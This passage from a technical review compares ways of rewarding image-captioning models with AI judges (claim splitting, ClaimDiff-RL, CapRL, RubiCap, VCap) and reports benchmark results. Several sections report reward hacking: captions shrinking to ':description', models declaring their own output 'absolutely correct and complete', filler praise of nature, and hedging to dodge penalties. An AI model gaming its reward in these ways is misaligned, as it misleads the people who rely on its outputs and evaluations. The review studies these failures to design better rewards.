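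Text-only results also provide no evidence that splitting answers into claims compensates for a weak judge. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026), language models compared an answer with a reference answer, either by splitting the answer into claims or by assessing it as a whole. On ASQA, a set of questions where the flawed answers left out part of the reference, splitting lowered accuracy for all four judges. Claude Opus 4.6, the best judge of whole answers, lost 7.25 points, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash Lite lost about 15. On common misconceptions, which contradict the reference, splitting raised accuracy by 0.5 to 3.25 points.

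The losses on ASQA occurred because a list of the answer's claims doesn't include what the answer leaves out. When Zhang's judges instead split the reference into claims and looked for each one in the answer, they beat whole-answer judging by 12.5 to 21.3 points. This method was close to ideal for the test because the flawed answers were constructed to lack half of the reference's items.

### How a bad split hides an error

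Suppose a photograph shows two boys on a beach. The younger boy is holding a red kite and the older one is watching him. A model writes: "The older boy is holding a red kite while the other, who may be his brother, watches him." A careless splitter might produce these claims:

| Claim | Likely verdict | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| There are two boys. | Accepted | Nothing |
| The kite is red. | Accepted | Nothing |
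| There is a red kite. | Accepted | It duplicates the claim above. |
| A boy is holding a kite. | Accepted | The claim has lost which boy it is. |
| The other is watching him. | Accepted | "The other" and "him" no longer refer to anyone in particular. |
| The boys are brothers. | Rejected, or a guess | The word "may" has disappeared. |

The judge accepts five of the six claims and may make no perceptual mistakes. But the description's only real error, swapping the boys, doesn't appear in any of the claims, and the one claim the judge might reject is a cautious remark that the splitter restated as fact.

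A better split has four claims: there are two boys, there is a red kite, the older boy is holding the red kite, and the younger boy is watching the older boy. It leaves out the remark about brothers, which can't be checked against the photograph. A competent judge now rejects the last two claims.

The better claims are also harder to check, since the judge has to find both boys, compare their ages and see who holds the kite. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *OmniHallu* that false claims about relations were the hardest to detect and false claims about objects the easiest. Small claims may therefore be easier to check partly because they leave out the difficult part of the original sentence.

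Real splitters make the same kinds of mistake. In one of Jing and colleagues' examples, a description mentions a person on a motorcycle "while others are walking alongside the road". ChatGPT split this into three claims, including "There are others" and "Others are walking". In another example, it split "The two suitcases in the image are black" into "There are two suitcases", "The suitcases are black" and "There are two suitcases" again. If the photograph showed three black suitcases, a perfect judge would accept one of these three claims. Jing and colleagues correct the list by removing the duplicate and adding "There are suitcases", and the same judge would then accept two of the three.

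Hedged claims are hard to score even when a splitter handles them carefully. FaithScore sets aside "which is likely a swan" as analysis and doesn't check it, so the model isn't penalized for expressing uncertainty. But if the bird is a goose, the mistake doesn't affect the score, and a model trained on such a score could learn to avoid penalties for wrong guesses by adding "likely".

One mistake can also count several times even when no claim is repeated. Roy and colleagues' guide for annotators includes a caption that describes a brown dog as black and mentions a red ball near its paws that isn't in the image. When the caption is split into claims, the ball produces three false ones ("ball", "red ball" and "red ball near the dog's front paws") and the dog's colour produces one. Under RLAIF-V's scoring, the ball would lower the score by three points and the colour by one.

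### How often splitters miss or repeat claims

Yang and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's claims with claims written by people for 300 samples of images, video and audio. Average coverage was 0.92, so about 8% of the reference claims were missing. Average redundancy was 1.15, which presumably means about 15% more claims than needed. Both were better for images alone, with coverage of 0.96 and redundancy of 1.08.

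If the splitter omits a claim, the claim never reaches the judge, so even a perfect judge couldn't catch an error in it. Image descriptions in this dataset contain 4.2 claims on average, so at a coverage of 0.96 the splitter would omit about one claim in every six descriptions. In descriptions with 20 claims, it would omit an average of 0.8 claims per description.

Yang and colleagues also tested their detection system without splitting responses into claims, and its score on image descriptions fell from 83.0 to 75.0. The comparison is less direct than it appears, because the score measures whether the system labels individual claims correctly. A system that judges only whole responses was bound to do worse, since it can't point to the false claim.

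Careful instructions reduce the errors. Vethiappan and colleagues told their splitter to replace unclear pronouns, keep a clause whole if splitting would distort it, and use as few facts as possible. One of the researchers checked 100 statements and found that the splitter added nothing to 98 and covered 96 completely. A smaller model completely covered only 88. Most of these statements contained one or two facts, however, and longer descriptions give a splitter more chances to lose track of what a word refers to. On AGITA-Bench's longer texts, annotators considered 93.4% of GPT-5.6 Sol's claims reasonable as written.

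### When one wrong verdict decides the result

Vethiappan and colleagues' separate-call method combines the verdicts by counting a statement as supported only if the image supports every fact in it. If the judge wrongly rejects 10% of true claims, independently, the method will fail to accept 27% of true statements with three facts and 34% of those with four. One wrong rejection is enough to make a true statement fail, whereas a judge of the whole statement can still accept it when one fact is doubtful and the others are obvious.

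Roy and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3.5-9B to check claims, then compared several ways of combining the same verdicts from it. Averaging worked best on all five benchmarks they tried. Using only the lowest score reduced the result from 68.9 to 62.9 on Winoground and from 70.1 to 55.4 on EqBen, a similar matching test.

Averaging has the opposite weakness, since a description with one false claim in 20 still scores 95% even when the judge catches the error. The average is acceptable for ranking two descriptions of the same image, where a difference of one claim is enough to put the better one first, but it is a poor way to decide whether a single description is free of errors.

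## ClaimDiff-RL: what claim checking leaves out

Checking only the claims a model states cannot detect what it omits, however the verdicts are combined, so a model can improve its score by saying less. RLAIF-V matched response lengths, but this did not fully prevent the problem.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CCCaption*, measured the loss directly. They trained Qwen3-VL-2B with GRPO and rewarded only the correctness of its claims, using an unchanged copy of the model as the judge. On images from OCRBench, which tests reading text in images, correctness rose from 82.3 to 83.6. To measure how much information the captions carried, they had another model answer the benchmark's questions from the captions alone, and its accuracy fell from 50.2% to 40.5%. On charts, correctness rose from 64.5 to 68.1 and the captions lost no information, so the loss depends on the kind of image.

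An obvious remedy is to reward the number of claims as well. Ye, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tried this on LLaVA-1.5 in *Painting with Words*. They scored the results on DeCapBench, which combines the correctness of a caption's claims with their coverage of a detailed human caption.

| Reward | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.5 | 25.6 |
| Share of claims that are correct | 25.2 | 26.2 |
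| Number of claims | 10.0 | 15.1 |
| Both | 34.5 | 37.7 |

Neither reward helped much alone, but together they worked well. Counting claims is still a crude way to reward coverage, because it weights trivial and important details equally and gives the judge no information about which facts are missing.

The same team had people rate 500 captions. The ratings correlated at 0.19 with FaithScore and 0.35 with RLAIF-V's score, both of which check only stated claims. They correlated at 0.66 with DCScore, the measure behind DeCapBench. DCScore also uses a human reference caption, but some of its lead may come from a stronger judge, GPT-4o.

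### Comparing two captions

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) makes omissions visible by giving the judge a reference caption, a second description of the same image. The judge then works through four steps:

1. It lists concrete differences between the two captions, such as the colour of an awning or the number of chairs.
2. For each difference, it looks at the image and decides whether the image supports one caption, both or neither.
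3. It records any error on either side and describes it in its own words, for example as a "count mismatch".
4. It rates the severity of each error. A false statement gets 3, a missing or incomplete detail 2, and a problem of style or tone 1.

The reference is only a guide to what to look at. If the trained model mentions something that is missing from the reference but supported by the image, the model has made no error, and the judge can record an omission in the reference.

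The procedure can miss an error that both captions share, such as a mention of apples that aren't in the image, because the judge checks the points on which the captions differ. Shared errors could occur fairly often here, since Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote both the reference captions and the captions on which the trained model was first fine-tuned.

### From differences to a reward

The default weights for the three severity levels are 1, 1.25 and 1.6. Let D be the number of differences, and let E_model and E_ref be the total weight of the errors on each side. The researchers tested two rewards, a relative one and an "actor-only" one that ignores the reference's errors:

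$$R_{\text{relative}} = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{E_{\text{model}} - E_{\text{ref}}}{1.6\,D} \qquad\qquad R_{\text{actor-only}} = 1 - \frac{E_{\text{model}}}{1.6\,D}$$

Suppose the fruit shop has a white wall, a price tag above the bananas and some more bananas at the back. The judge finds four differences:

| Difference | Trained model's caption | Reference caption | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
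| Apples | On the left | Not mentioned | Model, severity 3 |
| Price tag | Not mentioned | Above the bananas | Model, severity 2 |
| Wall | White | Green | Reference, severity 3 |
| Bananas at the back | Mentioned | Not mentioned | Reference, severity 2 |

The errors on each side add up to 1.6 + 1.25 = 2.85, so the relative reward is 0.5. The actor-only reward is 1 − 2.85/6.4, or about 0.55. The next table shows what happens if the model changes its caption.

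| Trained model's caption | Differences | Relative reward | Actor-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 4 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Apples removed | 3 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Apples and the bananas at the back removed | 2 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Apples removed, price tag added | 2 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

In this example, dropping the hallucination raises both rewards, and then dropping the mention of the bananas at the back lowers them. RLAIF-V bases its score on the number of rejected claims, so dropping a true detail can never lower the score.

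The actor-only reward protects true details only indirectly. If a caption leaves out the bananas at the back, the missing price tag becomes one error out of two differences instead of one out of three, which lowers the reward. A caption with no errors gets the full actor-only reward however little it adds to the reference. The relative reward also counts the reference's errors, but it averages them over the differences, so mentioning another correct detail doesn't always raise it. The caption in the last row would score 1.00 instead of 0.95 if it left out the bananas at the back, because the reference's serious error about the wall would then be the only difference. Both rewards divide by D, so a model can reduce an error's weight by creating many harmless differences.

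If the judge finds no differences, the caption gets a fixed neutral reward. A full reward would favour short, vague captions that give the judge nothing to compare.

### The penalty for hedging

A model can also avoid errors by writing "possibly red" or "red or orange". The judge has instructions to treat this as an error when the image is clear. In addition, a program searches the caption for hedging phrases and multiplies the reward by

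$$e^{-0.1\,\max(0,\; n - n_{\text{free}})}$$

where n is the number of hedges and n_free allows one for every 90 words. A 180-word caption with five hedges has three too many and loses 26% of its reward. The program doesn't look at the image, so it penalises justified uncertainty about a blurry photograph in the same way.

With the penalty, hedging phrases fell from 1.75 to 0.89 per 100 words. The penalty applies only above 1.1 per 100 words, so the model ended up slightly below the threshold. Hallucinations and omissions barely changed.

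### Whole-caption scores made the captions shorter

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-32B on Gemini's captions for two million images, then trained it with GRPO on 10,000 images, using eight captions per image and Gemini as the judge. For comparison, they trained the same model on Gemini's 0-to-10 score for the whole caption, once with the reference caption and once without it.

ClaimDiff-RL tested the models on 160 images with human-written captions. Gemini compared each model's caption with the human one, checked the differences against the image, and counted hallucinations and omissions. Training on either whole-caption score reduced hallucinations quickly, but the captions became much shorter and omitted more facts, especially without the reference. The scoring criteria included coverage, though the judge was also told to penalise hallucination more than omission. With the actor-only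 reward, hallucinations fell steadily without a large rise in omissions. The relative reward kept captions longest and omissions low.

The captioning benchmark Capability shows what the short captions lost. It has nine categories, three of which appear here alongside the overall average.

| Model | Average | Counting | Spatial relations | Scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, the judge | 75.7 | 48.5 | 62.8 | 80.3 |
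| Qwen3-VL-32B | 69.0 | 43.5 | 58.9 | 80.2 |
| Fine-tuned on Gemini's captions | 69.5 | 44.1 | 57.9 | 79.0 |
| Then whole-caption score, with reference | 67.9 | 37.0 | 57.2 | 78.3 |
| Then whole-caption score, no reference | 65.8 | 31.1 | 55.6 | 78.2 |
| Then actor-only reward | 69.3 | 45.6 | 59.0 | 79.3 |
| Then relative reward | 71.5 | 49.8 | 64.2 | 81.1 |

Counting declined most under the whole-caption scores, perhaps because a cautious model writes "several chairs" instead of a number. The run that combined a whole-caption score with a reference still had losses, although it used the same judge and kind of reference as ClaimDiff-RL. The reference alone was therefore not enough to prevent the losses, and the judge also had to compare the captions point by point.

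The initial fine-tuning itself lowered the model's average on five question-answering benchmarks from 66.9 to 58.2, and training with the relative reward then raised it only to 63.5. Applying the actor-only reward directly to the original Qwen model, without the fine-tuning, raised the average slightly, to 67.5.

### Other ways to raise a score without describing more

*CapRL* (Xing, Dong and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with two judges of whole captions that had opposite biases. One judge had been trained mostly on short captions and scored them higher, and the model's captions shrank until it wrote only ":description". The other scored long captions higher, and the model learned to add long passages unrelated to the image.

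Giving the judge a reference did not prevent this kind of exploit either. In an experiment in *RubiCap* (Huang, Salekin and colleagues, 2026), the judge scored whole captions alongside a reference, and two small models learned to praise their own work. On most test images, they wrote that the description was "absolutely correct and complete" and described almost nothing. The larger model's captions beat those of its untrained version in only 7.8% of comparisons. In one experiment in *VCap* (2026), the instructions explicitly tell the judge to penalise such remarks.

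Rewards based on separate claims have similar weaknesses. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) rewarded Qwen2.5-VL-3B for correct claims, coverage of a reference caption and good writing. In one version, the model filled its captions with remarks about balance, harmony and the beauty of nature, and its DCScore fell from 43.3 to 39.2. To fix this, they accepted a claim only if a person could point to what it describes. In another version, they removed a rule about caption length, and the average caption shrank from 131 to 81 tokens even though they still rewarded coverage.

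### Trading hallucinations against omissions

Because ClaimDiff-RL records the two kinds of error separately, developers can choose how heavily to penalize each one. The researchers trained with three sets of severity weights, using the relative reward without the hedging penalty.

| Weights for severity 1, 2 and 3 | Hallucinations per caption | Omissions per caption |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
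| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

With equal weights, the model made more claims and more of them were false. Raising the weights for serious errors removed 0.86 hallucinations per caption and added 0.43 omissions, so the model avoided two hallucinations for each additional omission. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the captions are for. None of the settings reduced both hallucinations and omissions.

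### Without a reference, the judge finds fewer errors

To find out what the reference contributes, the researchers had Gemini examine one model's captions of the 160 test images twice, once with the human captions for comparison and once with only the image and the model's caption. In the second case, Gemini split the caption into atomic claims and checked each one, then wrote its own checklist of important facts and looked for them in the caption.

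| What Gemini found | With human reference | Without reference |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations per caption | 1.52 | 0.97 |
| Omissions per caption | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Captions with a hallucination, out of 160 | 111 | 77 |

When Gemini judged the same captions without the reference, it found 36% fewer hallucinations and 45% fewer omissions. The drop in omissions makes sense, since a judge that overlooks something in the image will also leave it off its checklist.

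The drop in hallucinations is more surprising, because every false claim was still in the caption to be checked. A likely explanation is that the judge looks more closely where the reference conflicts with the caption. "There are three chairs" may seem plausible until the reference mentions four. Someone therefore has to propose what to check, which appears to help even with claims already in the caption.

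The two sets of instructions also differed in other ways. For example, without the reference, Gemini had to ignore minor background details when looking for omissions. Some of the extra hallucinations could be false alarms in which Gemini trusted the human caption over the image, but false alarms probably don't explain the whole difference. In a separate audit, people judged 13% of Gemini's labels to be wrong. Even if 13% of the hallucinations it found with the reference were false alarms, about 1.3 per caption would remain, still well above 0.97.

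This experiment tested only the detection of errors. In training, the reference may matter less. When Ye, Saveris and colleagues removed the reward for covering the reference, their model's DCScore fell only from 52.0 to 51.8. But their length rule still withheld the reward for good writing from captions less than half as long as the reference, so training still used the reference to discourage short captions. When they kept the coverage reward but used older, weaker references, the score dropped to 46.8, so rewarding coverage of a poor reference can be worse than not rewarding coverage at all.

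### How far to trust the judge's counts

For the audit, three experts reviewed about 300 of Gemini's labels on roughly 100 captions and agreed with 87% of them. Because they reviewed only labels Gemini had produced, the audit provides little evidence about errors Gemini missed.

The researchers also had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 count the errors in captions by three models. They then calculated the correlation between the two judges' rankings of the captions, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

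| Captions by | Hallucinations, with reference | Omissions, with reference | Hallucinations, no reference | Omissions, no reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three models | 0.537 | 0.334 | 0.377 | 0.284 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.651 | 0.372 | 0.419 | 0.302 |
| After relative reward | 0.452 | 0.270 | 0.321 | 0.192 |
| After actor-only reward | 0.459 | 0.288 | 0.256 | 0.166 |

The judges agreed only moderately about hallucinations and even less about omissions. They can check a claim against the image, but whether a missing detail was important enough to mention is partly a matter of taste. Rewards for coverage are therefore noisier than rewards for accuracy. Counts averaged over many captions are more reliable than the count for any one caption.

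Agreement was lower for both models trained with ClaimDiff-RL. The researchers attribute this to the models making subtler mistakes, which are harder to judge. Training against Gemini may also have taught the models to make errors that Gemini misses and GPT-5.2 catches. Gemini's counts would then make the models look better than they are. The results of the 160-image test can't rule this out, because Gemini was the judge in both training and that test.

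### A stronger judge that the model passed on three skills

Gemini was the stronger model overall, averaging 75.7 on Capability against 69.0 for the original Qwen3-VL-32B. ClaimDiff-RL is therefore another case of a stronger model supervising a weaker one. Gemini wrote the captions for fine-tuning, wrote the references and judged the results.

Even so, the model trained with the relative reward passed Gemini on counting (49.8 against 48.5), spatial relations (64.2 against 62.8) and scenes (81.1 against 80.3). These margins are small and come from a single training run. The gains over the fine-tuned model are more convincing, about 6 points each on counting and spatial relations. Imitating Gemini's captions had hardly changed these two scores, and they improved only once Gemini judged the model's own captions.

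The vision encoder, the part of the model that processes the image, stayed frozen during training, so the model must have learned to make better use of visual information it already had. Character recognition, which depends on knowing the characters' names, did not improve. Its score went from 44.5 to 43.1, while Gemini's was 69.2.

### CapRL: can a model that sees only the caption answer questions?

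Xing and colleagues found a way to reward coverage without a reference caption. In CapRL, the reward depends on how useful the caption is to a model that cannot see the image:

1. A large vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, writes multiple-choice questions about each image.
2. A filter keeps a question only if the small Qwen2.5-VL-3B answers it correctly with the image and incorrectly without it.
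3. The trained model writes a caption without seeing the questions.
4. A text-only model, Qwen2.5-3B, reads the caption and answers the questions.
5. The share of correct answers is the reward for GRPO.

If the caption doesn't mention that a frisbee is red, the text-only model can only guess its colour, so an omission lowers the reward. A false statement that leads to a wrong answer also lowers it. Praise and vague remarks don't help the model answer. The filter uses the same small model that CapRL trains, so the questions concern things this model can generally make out.

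The judge in CapRL cannot process images. The visual knowledge comes from the 72B model that writes the questions and their answers, so those questions replace the reference caption as the source of what to check.

Xing and colleagues tested the captions by having a text-only model use them to answer questions from several benchmarks. Its average accuracy was 39.9% with captions from the 3B model before CapRL training and 48.3% after, the same as with captions from the 72B model. The test favours CapRL because it is almost identical to the training reward. Training with one question per image worked nearly as well as with three, presumably because a model that doesn't know the question has to describe everything that might come up.

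CapRL has the opposite weakness to claim checking. The model is not penalized for an invented detail that no question covers. Tang and colleagues found that the CapRL model's captions were slightly less correct than those of its untrained version (66.9 against 67.8). Ye, Saveris and colleagues found that they were also three times as long and did worse in direct comparisons with other models' captions. According to Huang and colleagues, the model often adds that its description should contain enough information for "a pure text model" to answer any question.

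Tang and colleagues' own method, CCCaption, combines the two approaches. It uses questions from four models to reward coverage and checks up to five claims from the caption to discourage hallucinations. On OCRBench, the captions became more informative (from 50.2 to 55.3) and slightly more correct (from 82.3 to 83.1), whereas rewarding correctness alone had lowered the informativeness score by almost 10 points.

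RubiCap gets its proposals from five stronger models, which each describe the image. Gemini 2.5 Pro compares their captions with the trained model's and turns what the model missed or got wrong into yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the caption gives the words written on a cake. Gemini accepts a detail only if at least three of the five captions mention it. A text-only 7B judge then checks new captions against the criteria. Captions from a 7B model trained this way beat those from the same model before this training in 70.8% of comparisons. But Gemini writes the criteria after seeing only one of the model's captions, so if another caption contains a new hallucination, the judge may have no criterion that covers it.

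## VCap: weak reference captions and a model of what they can detect

ClaimDiff-RL and RubiCap both rely on stronger models to point out what a caption missed or got wrong. *VCap*, from May 2026, takes its reference captions from a much weaker model, Qwen3-VL-8B, which is also the model it trains. It argues mathematically that a weak reference makes the training signal weaker but doesn't limit how good the captions can become.

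### From a weak caption to a reward

The researchers call the reference a "witness" and the image an "adjudicator". As in *ClaimDiff-RL*, the reference suggests what to check and the image settles it. A frozen judge receives the image, the reference and a new caption, and does three things in one pass:

1. It looks for facts that are in the reference but not in the new caption. A gap counts as an omission only if the image supports the missing fact.
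2. It looks for points on which the two captions contradict each other. A contradiction counts as an error only if the image shows that the new caption is wrong.
3. It lists the confirmed problems and gives whole-number scores from 0 to 10 for correctness, completeness and text quality.

The reward is a weighted sum that runs from 0 to 1:

$$r = 0.05\,s_{\text{correct}} + 0.04\,s_{\text{complete}} + 0.01\,s_{\text{text}}$$

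Suppose the reference caption for the fruit shop mentions the price tag and wrongly calls the white wall green. If the new caption leaves out the price tag and calls the wall white, the judge should record one omission and no error.

The researchers trained with GRPO on about 29,000 images from COCONut, a re-annotated version of COCO, with eight captions per image. After round 1, the trained model described the same images again, and its descriptions became the references for round 2. Round 2 started from the original Qwen3-VL-8B, so the two rounds should differ only in their references.

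### The chance that a reference exposes a problem

In the mathematical argument, an image is a list of N facts. The reference contains m of them. The new caption states c of them correctly and makes e errors, each a false statement about one of the N facts, such as calling a white wall green. All of these facts, including the ones the errors are about, are picked from the list at random and independently of each other.

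The reference could contain any of C(N, m) sets of facts, where C(N, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from N. Of these sets, C(c, m) lie entirely within the facts that the caption got right. The chance that the caption covers the whole reference is therefore

$$P_{\text{cover}} = \frac{\binom{c}{m}}{\binom{N}{m}} = \frac{c}{N}\cdot\frac{c-1}{N-1}\cdots\frac{c-m+1}{N-m+1}$$

The errors can fall on C(N, e) sets of facts, and C(N − m, e) of these sets avoid the reference. The chance that no error meets a reference fact is

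$$P_{\text{escape}} = \frac{\binom{N-m}{e}}{\binom{N}{e}}$$

Suppose an image has 20 facts and a reference caption states 5 of them, picked at random. A caption with 15 of the 20 facts correct includes all 5 with a probability of 15/20 × 14/19 × 13/18 × 12/17 × 11/16, or 0.19. With 18 correct facts, the probability is 0.55. If a caption gets two facts wrong, the probability that the reference reveals neither error is 15/20 × 14/19, which is also 0.55. With four errors, the probability that it reveals none is 0.28.

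The figure 0.55 appears twice because both formulas give the chance that a given number of problems all go undetected. A caption with 18 of the 20 facts has two omissions, and it covers the reference exactly when both omissions fall outside the reference's five facts. The same table therefore works for both omissions and errors.

| Omissions (or errors), out of 20 facts | Reference with 1 fact | Reference with 5 facts | Reference with 10 facts |
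|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.000005 |

In every column, the best caption is the one with no omissions and no errors. The size of the reference changes only how fast the chance falls. A reward for imitating the reference would instead make the best caption a copy of the reference, including its mistakes.

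VCap adds that a larger reference sharpens the signal. In absolute terms, this holds only for captions that are already good. Fixing a caption's last omission raises its chance of covering every reference fact from 0.50 to 1 with ten reference facts, and from 0.95 to 1 with one. But if a caption has ten omissions, fixing one raises that chance by 0.05 with one reference fact and by only 0.00005 with ten, because the caption will almost certainly still miss at least one of the ten.

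These formulas simplify the reward by treating it as two pass-or-fail tests. The judge actually reads everything once and picks three numbers, which is closer to judging the whole response after listing its problems. If the completeness score follows the share of reference facts that the caption covers, its expected value is c/N whatever the size of the reference. A larger reference then only reduces the noise. For a caption with 15 of 20 facts, the standard deviation of that share is 0.17 with five reference facts and 0.10 with ten. GRPO also rescales the rewards within each group of captions, so how steeply the reward rises matters less than whether the better caption reliably gets the higher score. The remaining conclusion is that small references make the reward noisier without favouring worse captions.

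### Where the assumptions fail

Real references are not random samples of the facts, because an 8B model mentions the large and obvious things and tends to leave out the same small ones. Suppose it never mentions 5 of the 20 facts. A caption with the other 15 then covers every possible reference, so its chance of covering the reference is 1 instead of 0.19, and adding the last five facts doesn't raise it. In this case the best achievable caption does depend on the references. The judge's instructions cover omissions in general, so it may notice some of the missing facts without the reference's help, but it did badly when it worked without a reference.

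Invented objects don't fit the mathematical model well either, because they don't replace a true fact the way a wrong wall colour does. If the reference mentions only bananas at the front of a shop, it doesn't contradict a caption that adds apples on the left, even if the shop has no apples. The instructions tell the judge to penalise invented objects, but the formulas give no reason to expect the reference to help it find them.

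The same model writes both captions, so they are also likely to share errors, and a shared error produces no contradiction to investigate. If a caption contains four errors and the reference shares two of them, only the other two can be detected, so the chance that all four go undetected rises from 0.28 to 0.55.

Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Robust Hyper-Detailed Image Captioning*, tested how well comparing a model's captions reveals errors in them. They had LLaVA-NeXT write 40 captions per image and counted how many mentioned each object, which people had labelled as real or hallucinated. Hallucinated objects tended to appear in fewer captions, and the count separated them from real ones with an AUROC of 0.74. Asking the same model about each object on its own did better, at 0.81. Comparing captions failed for objects that came after about the 192nd token, because hallucinations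 there recurred too consistently for the count to identify them. LLaVA-NeXT is an older model, but the finding is a concern for VCap, whose captions run to about 1,500 words.

### How CapMAS and DeCapBench score a caption

VCap's image results come from two benchmarks. CapMAS is the name of a system for correcting captions that Lee and colleagues built, and the VCap researchers use it for the three measures from the same work:

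- CLAIR: a language model compares the caption with a human one and gives an overall score.
- Factuality: GPT-4o splits the caption into atomic claims and judges each against the image and the human caption. The score is the share it accepts.
- Coverage: as in CapRL, a language model answers multiple-choice questions from the caption alone. There are 19,899 questions, about 50 per image.

The factuality score includes many false alarms. When Lee and colleagues tested it on human-written captions, it averaged only 62.8%. Replacing some of the objects' attributes with false ones lowered the average to 60.9%, and changing relations lowered it to 51.9%.

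DeCapBench, from Ye, Zeng and colleagues, also splits captions into claims. Its precision is the share of claims that GPT-4o accepts after looking at the image. Its recall gives credit for true claims that the human caption lacks:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{matched facts} + \text{extra true claims}}{\text{facts in the human caption} + \text{extra true claims}}$$

If a caption matches 10 of the 20 facts in the human caption, its recall is 50%. Adding ten true claims about other things raises its recall to 20/30, or 67%, which gives longer captions an advantage if they stay accurate. Both benchmarks use the same 400 images from ImageInWords, a dataset of very detailed captions, so they are not independent tests.

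### Results on images and video

| Model | CapMAS average | CapMAS factuality | CapMAS coverage | DeCapBench precision | DeCapBench recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, untrained | 77.91 | 76.25 | 71.30 | 82.73 | 55.61 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 77.60 | 77.12 | 71.23 | 79.76 | 55.99 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.36 | 81.99 | 73.92 | 86.27 | 60.08 |
| VCap, round 1 | 81.52 | 81.48 | 73.95 | 87.80 | 58.83 |
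| VCap, round 2 | 83.53 | 86.42 | 74.18 | 86.42 | 60.92 |

After round 2, the 8B model scored above GPT-5.4 on every measure in the table. But the untrained 8B model already had a higher CapMAS average than Qwen3-VL-235B, which is about 30 times as large. This suggests that the benchmark depends heavily on how a model writes its captions, so the lead over GPT-5.4 is limited evidence that the 8B model perceives images better.

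Round 2 is the better test of the theory because only the references changed. The average rose by two points, mostly because factuality rose by 4.9. DeCapBench's precision, which also measures the share of true claims, fell by 1.4 points on the same set of images, so the paper's claim that round 2 improved every metric is not quite right, and it's hard to tell whether accuracy improved.

Better references could have produced the gain in round 2 by raising the limit on what the model could learn, not just by speeding up learning. Training much longer with the weak references would help distinguish the two by showing whether the model catches up. The researchers trained for one pass over the images in each round and report no such test.

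In their example of a street scene, the untrained model wrote that three pedestrians were walking from left to right. After round 1, it wrote that they were walking from right to left, so one of the two captions is wrong. The round 1 caption also added a utility pole and a light band on one person's jacket. The round 2 caption left out both, although the researchers write that it preserved the earlier facts. It also added remarks about "fleeting moments" and a "slightly voyeuristic" perspective.

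The video results conflict with the prediction that omissions and errors shrink together. On VCapsBench, which tests video captions with questions, coverage rose from 71.7% of the questions before training to 83.0% after round 1, but the error rate also rose, from 11.8% to 14.0%. The researchers explain that longer captions have more chances to be wrong. But the error rate already seems to be a share of the covered questions, because coverage multiplied by the share without errors gives the reported accuracy for every model in their main comparison. More claims alone would therefore not raise it. The newly covered details may have been harder to get right.

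### The judge hardly needed the image

To see what each input contributed, the researchers repeated round 1 with part of the judge's input missing.

| What the judge saw besides the new caption | CapMAS average | CapMAS coverage | DeCapBench precision | DeCapBench recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 77.91 | 71.30 | 82.73 | 55.61 |
| Image and reference | 81.52 | 73.95 | 87.80 | 58.83 |
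| Reference only | 81.04 | 73.77 | 86.87 | 56.45 |
| Image only | 77.65 | 70.24 | 85.80 | 53.24 |

When the judge had only the image to check captions against, it did not improve results on CapMAS. On DeCapBench, precision rose and recall fell, as one would expect if the model learned to put less in its captions. Xing and colleagues had similar trouble with judges of whole captions. The judge in VCap evidently needs something to compare the caption with. Similarly, Gemini found fewer errors without a reference in ClaimDiff-RL.

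The more surprising result came from a judge that compared the two captions without seeing the image. It produced 87% of the gain on CapMAS and 60% of the gain on DeCapBench, measured by the average of precision and recall. This judge can't tell which caption is right when the two disagree. By the researchers' classification, its reward amounts to imitation of the reference, which should have limited the model to its level before training.

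A likely explanation is that claims appearing in two captions by the same model are more often true, as the AUROC of 0.74 for LLaVA-NeXT suggests, and training against a second caption would favour these claims. The completeness score also encourages the model to include everything it might have mentioned on another attempt. Neither effect requires checking a claim against an image, so most of VCap's improvement on CapMAS is not evidence that checking is easier than describing.

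The separate scores worked as intended. Without the correctness score, factuality fell to 76.0, about where it was before training. Without the completeness score, recall on DeCapBench fell to 55.3.

### Imitating the best of eight captions

Reinforcement learning might only make a model more consistent at writing captions it could already produce on a good attempt. To test this, the researchers had the model write eight captions per image before any reinforcement learning, then fine-tuned it on the caption with the highest VCap reward for each image.

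| Training for Qwen3-VL-8B | CapMAS average | DeCapBench average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.91 | 69.17 |
| Best of 8 captions by the untrained model | 77.65 | 67.97 |
| GRPO, round 1 | 81.52 | 73.32 |
| Best of 8 captions by the round 1 model | 82.00 | 72.53 |
| GRPO, round 2 | 83.53 | 73.67 |
| Best of 8 captions by the round 2 model | 83.02 | 72.99 |

Fine-tuning on captions selected from the untrained model's output didn't help, while imitating the trained models reproduced nearly all of their gains. So a single round of selection can't explain the improvement. But GRPO samples again after each update, so it can build on small gains many times. A fair comparison would repeat the selection and fine-tuning in the same way. The paper also doesn't report scores for the selected captions themselves, which would show how good the untrained model's best attempts were.

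### What people found in the captions

For a human evaluation, five models each described the same 500 images. Qwen3-VL-235B compared every caption with each of the other four and listed apparent omissions and errors. An automatic filter removed obvious mistakes from this list. Annotators then checked the remaining claims and ranked the five captions for each image.

| Captions by | Average words | Confirmed omissions | Confirmed errors | Average rank by people | Average rank by VCap reward |
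|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCap, round 2 | 1,511 | 4,137 | 494 | 2.27 | 1.46 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro (ByteDance) | 497 | 4,289 | 442 | 2.85 | 2.19 |
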